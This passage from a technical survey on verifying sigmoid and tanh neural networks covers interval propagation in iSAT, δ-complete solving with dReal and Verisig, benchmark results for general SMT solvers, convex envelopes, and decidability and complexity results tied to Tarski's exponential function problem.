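Propagation can also stall. Suppose that both neurons compute x₁ + x₂, so their difference is again zero, and the solver assumes a₁ − a₂ > 0.1. It narrows z₁ to [−1.27, 2] and z₂ to [−2, 1.27]. But x₁ = z₁ − x₂ can still take any value in [−1, 1], because x₂ can compensate. Unless the solver detects that the two sums are the same, it has to split the range of an input and try each half. When a neuron adds hundreds of pixels, the others can compensate far more for any one pixel, so propagation does little to narrow that pixel's range.

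### The sigmoid propagator in iSAT

iSAT, the successor of the HySAT solver that NeVer used in 2010, combines this narrowing with a search over logical cases. It narrows until nothing changes, then splits a variable's range and continues with one part. When a part becomes empty, iSAT goes back and tries another. If every part is empty, the constraints are unsatisfiable and the property is proved. Otherwise iSAT often returns only a candidate solution, a small range for each variable in which a solution might lie, which someone then has to check.

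Grundt and colleagues compared three ways of giving iSAT a sigmoid:

- The dedicated encoding adds a new propagator that applies σ and σ⁻¹ directly.
- The compositional encoding uses operations that iSAT already has. Since iSAT has no division, it writes a = σ(z) as 1 = a(1 + e^(−z)).
- The approximating encoding covers the curve from −8 to 8 with boxes of width 0.5, and each tail with one more box.

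The dedicated propagator rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up to a number the computer can store, so it never discards a real solution. However, two tests for open endpoints seem to be swapped in the printed algorithms. As printed, the backward step excludes its lower endpoint whenever that endpoint is 0, so it would derive z > 0 from a ≥ 0.5 and lose the solution z = 0.

The first experiment used 16 networks that advise a train on emergency braking. Each had between two and five hidden layers of 12 to 100 neurons, and its inputs were the train's speed and position and the position of the train ahead. With four queries per network and a limit of four hours per run, the results were as follows:

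| Encoding | Runs finished, of 64 | Total time | Average finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 36 | 4.87 days | about 8 minutes |
| Compositional | 32 | 5.74 days | about 18 minutes |
| Approximating | 26 | 7.14 days | about 45 minutes |

The last column is the total time minus four hours for each timeout. Most of the total time went into runs that timed out. A finished run is not necessarily a proof, because it may end with a candidate solution.

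The boxes did worst, although they remove all exponentials from the solver's problem. In one of the four scenarios, the solver proved the property for two networks with the other two encodings and for none with the boxes. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the many "if" conditions make the logical part of the search harder, but they did not test this. Pulina and Tacchella's method would have narrowed the cells after a failure, so this comparison is not quite a test of it.

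iSAT also spent a surprising amount of time just reading in long sums, because it built lopsided expression trees for them. After Grundt and colleagues changed the program to build balanced trees, both preprocessing and solving became faster. They used the improved version for two harder tasks.

In the first, the network had to advise braking whenever the train was less than 400 metres from the one ahead and travelling at between 20 and 80 metres per second. The dedicated propagator proved this for six of the 16 networks, and the compositional encoding proved it for two. The six included a network with four layers of 50 neurons but not the one with four layers of 12, so size was not the only factor.

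The second task was to prove robustness on MNIST for 20 images, with a radius of 0.01 and networks of 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons. Each query compared the correct label with one rival, which gave 360 queries. The dedicated propagator proved 119 and the compositional encoding 118, and the remaining queries timed out. The choice between them therefore made almost no difference on these networks, perhaps because most of the difficulty comes from the long sums. By comparison, DeepZ took at most 35 seconds per image on larger sigmoid networks, although their training had made them more robust.

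Grundt and colleagues conclude that a dedicated propagator is worth writing only for a function that occurs often. They think iSAT's main strength is that it can quickly support unusual activation functions by composing existing operations.

In an earlier study with the same family of solvers, *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) examined a controller for the inverted pendulum, a cart that has to keep a pole upright. According to Ehlers, they used bounded model checking, which checks whether the system can reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. They extended the solver iSAT3 to do this, but the problem was already challenging with 26 nodes. Each additional step requires another copy of the network and of the pendulum's nonlinear equations, so even a small controller produces a large problem.

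### Satisfiable up to δ

iSAT's candidate solutions point to a general difficulty. Interval arithmetic can show that a box contains no solution, but it usually cannot show that an equation with exponentials holds exactly somewhere inside a box. Gao and Avigad (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, turned this limitation into a definition. For a chosen δ > 0, a δ-complete solver returns one of two answers:

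- "unsatisfiable", which means that no values satisfy the original constraints;
- "δ-satisfiable", which means that some values satisfy the constraints after each has been loosened by δ.

dReal is the best-known solver of this kind. When the constraints describe a violation of a safety property, the two answers have very different value. "Unsatisfiable" is a full proof, with no tolerance attached. "δ-satisfiable" leaves the query open, because the violation may exist only in the loosened problem. The user can run the real network on the input that the solver found, or repeat the query with a smaller δ.

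Both answers can be correct for the same query. If the example is written as the single inequality f > 0.48, loosening it gives roughly f ≥ 0.48 − δ. The true maximum of f is 0.0179 below 0.48, so the solver must answer "unsatisfiable" if δ is smaller than 0.0179 and may give either answer if δ is larger.

How small δ has to be also depends on how the query is written. If the two sums, the two sigmoids and the limit are five separate constraints, each loosened by δ, the errors add up to about 3.4δ at the output, and a proof is guaranteed only when δ is below about 0.0053. In a deeper network, later weights can magnify the tolerance allowed in early layers.

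*MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026) removes the need to choose δ. Its solver loosens only the constraints that contain functions such as the exponential. It starts with a large δ, such as 1, and halves it after every "δ-satisfiable" answer. It never reports that answer to the user, so its verdicts are sound in the ordinary sense. With the example written as a single inequality and a starting δ of 1, it would need at most seven runs, since the seventh value, 1/64, is below 0.0179. Like NeVer's loop, it might never stop if the limit were exactly tanh(0.5).

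Gao and Avigad's definition also covers solutions of differential equations, which gives another exact way to describe a sigmoid. *Verisig* uses the function g(t) = σ(tz), which satisfies

g′(t) = z·g(t)(1 − g(t)), with g(0) = 0.5.

The function σ(tz) satisfies a differential equation in t and equals σ(z) at t = 1. Verisig uses this to turn each layer of the network into one unit of time in a system of differential equations, so a tool for analysing physical systems can treat the controller and the machine it controls as one system. This translation makes the verification problem δ-decidable. The paper's experiments, however, used Flow*, which encloses the solutions with Taylor models. Flow* doesn't guarantee δ-decidability but handles more variables.

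In one experiment, a controller with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons drove an underpowered car that has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. The paper divided the starting positions, from −0.6 to −0.4, into 13 intervals and proved for 12 of them that the car reaches the top with a score of at least 90. Each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. The proof failed for the leftmost interval, and a simulation from −0.6 scored 88, so the property was false there.

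### General-purpose solvers in 2023

Guidotti and colleagues tested how well standard SMT solvers cope with smooth networks when nobody adapts them to the task. Their networks predicted two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor, and had at most 64 hidden neurons. A query asked whether changing each input by up to ε could change an output by more than a given tolerance. There were 30 queries for each activation function, with a limit of one hour:

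| Solver | ReLU solved | Sigmoid solved | Tanh solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| cvc5 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Z3 | 26 | not supported | not supported |
| Yices2 | 26 | not supported | not supported |

For one network with 32 neurons, MathSAT needed 0.045 seconds with ReLU and 1,475 seconds for the corresponding query with sigmoid.

Even the seven successes prove only a weak property. All of them use a tolerance of 1, and the data were scaled to run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, so a change of 1 is at least half of the whole range. With the stricter tolerance of 0.1, every ReLU query had a counterexample. If the same is true of the sigmoid networks, running the network on some inputs might have settled many of the queries that MathSAT and cvc5 could not.

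The encoding may explain part of the result for tanh. Guidotti and colleagues defined tanh as a fraction containing both e^z and e^(−z), whereas the equivalent form 2σ(2z) − 1 needs only one exponential. They did not test iSAT or dReal, so the results do not show how solvers built around interval propagation would perform.

### Envelopes in global optimisation

A verifier can also search for the network's maximum output and compare it with the limit. The maximum occurs at an input x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every other input y. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends δ-complete solving to statements that contain "for every", including global optimisation problems.

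Numerical global optimisers usually work with envelopes instead, which are the lowest concave function above the curve and the highest convex function below it. For sigmoid on [−2, 2], the upper envelope is a straight line from x = −2 to the tangent point at x = 0.917, then follows the curve. The lower envelope follows the curve to x = −0.917, then is a straight line to x = 2. Because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, the tangent points for tanh on [−1, 1] are at half these values, about ±0.46.

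The optimiser replaces each equation a = σ(z) with the condition that a lies between the two envelopes. The resulting problem is convex, so any local maximum is also global, and this maximum is an upper bound on the network's largest output. Running the real network on the input that attains it gives a lower bound. If the limit lies between the two bounds, the optimiser uses branch and bound, splitting the problem into parts and computing new envelopes for each.

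On the example network, the first step is enough. The relaxed problem has its maximum at (0, 1), where the pre-activations are 1 and −1. The envelopes coincide with the curve at both values, so the upper bound of 0.4621 is the exact maximum.

A pair of lines has to be chosen before it is clear where the bounds need to be tight, but an envelope is as tight as the best valid line at every point. On [−2, 2], replacing the least-area lines with envelopes reduces the enclosed area only from 0.218 to 0.179. On the asymmetric interval [−1, 5], it reduces the area from 1.50 to 0.91, because the upper envelope bends with the curve as it flattens.

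With one hidden layer, the envelopes give the same bound as the best possible lines. For g = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), for example, both give 0.307. Envelopes do not require a search for tangent points, but the optimiser has to solve a convex program with variables for every neuron, which is much slower than backward substitution on a large network. The limit on single-neuron lines also applies to envelopes.

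### The link to Tarski's problem

None of these solvers is guaranteed to answer every exact query about a sigmoid network. Whether any algorithm could do so depends on a question that the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. He had found a procedure that decides every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, and he asked whether one exists when the exponential function is also allowed.

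*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* translates between network verification and Tarski's problem in both directions. A network translates easily into arithmetic because a = σ(z) is equivalent to a(e^z + 1) = e^z. A procedure for Tarski's problem would therefore decide every query about sigmoid and tanh networks.

The other direction has to recover multiplication and exponentials from activation functions. For x between 0 and 1, the inverse functions satisfy

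σ⁻¹(x) = ln(x) − ln(1 − x),

2 tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves ln(x) − ln(1 + x). Adding ln(1 + x) gives ln(x), and the paper gets ln(1 + x) from a third activation function, NLReLU(x) = ln(max(0, x) + 1). The logarithm yields products, through ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b), and a restricted form of the exponential that is known to be enough for Tarski's problem.

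The equivalence is therefore proved only for networks that may also contain NLReLU, a rarely used function. For networks with just sigmoid, tanh and ReLU, only the first direction is proved, so verification might still be decidable even if Tarski's problem is undecidable. The paper leaves a proof without NLReLU to future work.

*Verisig* explains that Tarski's problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture, which is unproven, is a number theory claim about the algebraic relations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials.

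For one hidden layer, the proof in *Verisig* avoids the conjecture by substitution. In the example, put p = e^(−x₁) and q = e^(−x₂). Then

f = 1/(1 + pq) − q/(p + q),

and Tarski's original procedure can decide the property, provided that the limits on p and q are rational numbers. Here they are 1/e and e, which are irrational, but widening the range slightly to [1/2.72, 2.72] solves the problem. The maximum of f rises only to 0.4624, so the procedure would still prove f ≤ 0.48. With a second hidden layer, exponentials of fractions in p and q appear, and the substitution no longer removes them.

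### Complexity with a tolerance

Allowing a small error makes the problem decidable but not easy. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies a version with a tolerance δ and a region of forbidden outputs. The answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. If outputs above 0.48 are forbidden and δ = 0.005, the answer for the example must be "no", because its maximum output of 0.462 is below 0.48 − 2δ = 0.47.

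The paper's NP-completeness result covers sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, and it holds even if no layer has more than six neurons. The problem is in NP because an input can serve as a short certificate for a "yes" answer. A program can evaluate the network on that input with an error of at most δ/4 and accept if the computed output is within 1.5δ of the region. The error cannot change the answer, because the computed distance is at most 1.25δ in a "yes" case and more than 1.75δ in a "no" case.

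The paper proves hardness by first showing that ReLU networks of width 4 can encode hard problems, then approximating each ReLU layer with smooth neurons to within a small error, which takes two additional neurons per layer. Narrow networks are therefore not easy in general, and the difficulty comes from depth. The proof constructs worst-case networks, and the paper says that its analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained ones.

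Neither result rules out approximate proofs. Decidability requires one algorithm that settles every query, including those where the maximum exactly equals the limit. Splitting eventually settles all other queries, and NP-completeness only limits how quickly it can do so in the worst case. A violation always has a short certificate, but some true properties have no short proof unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Many others have short proofs, such as the two pairs of lines that bound the example network by 0.463.
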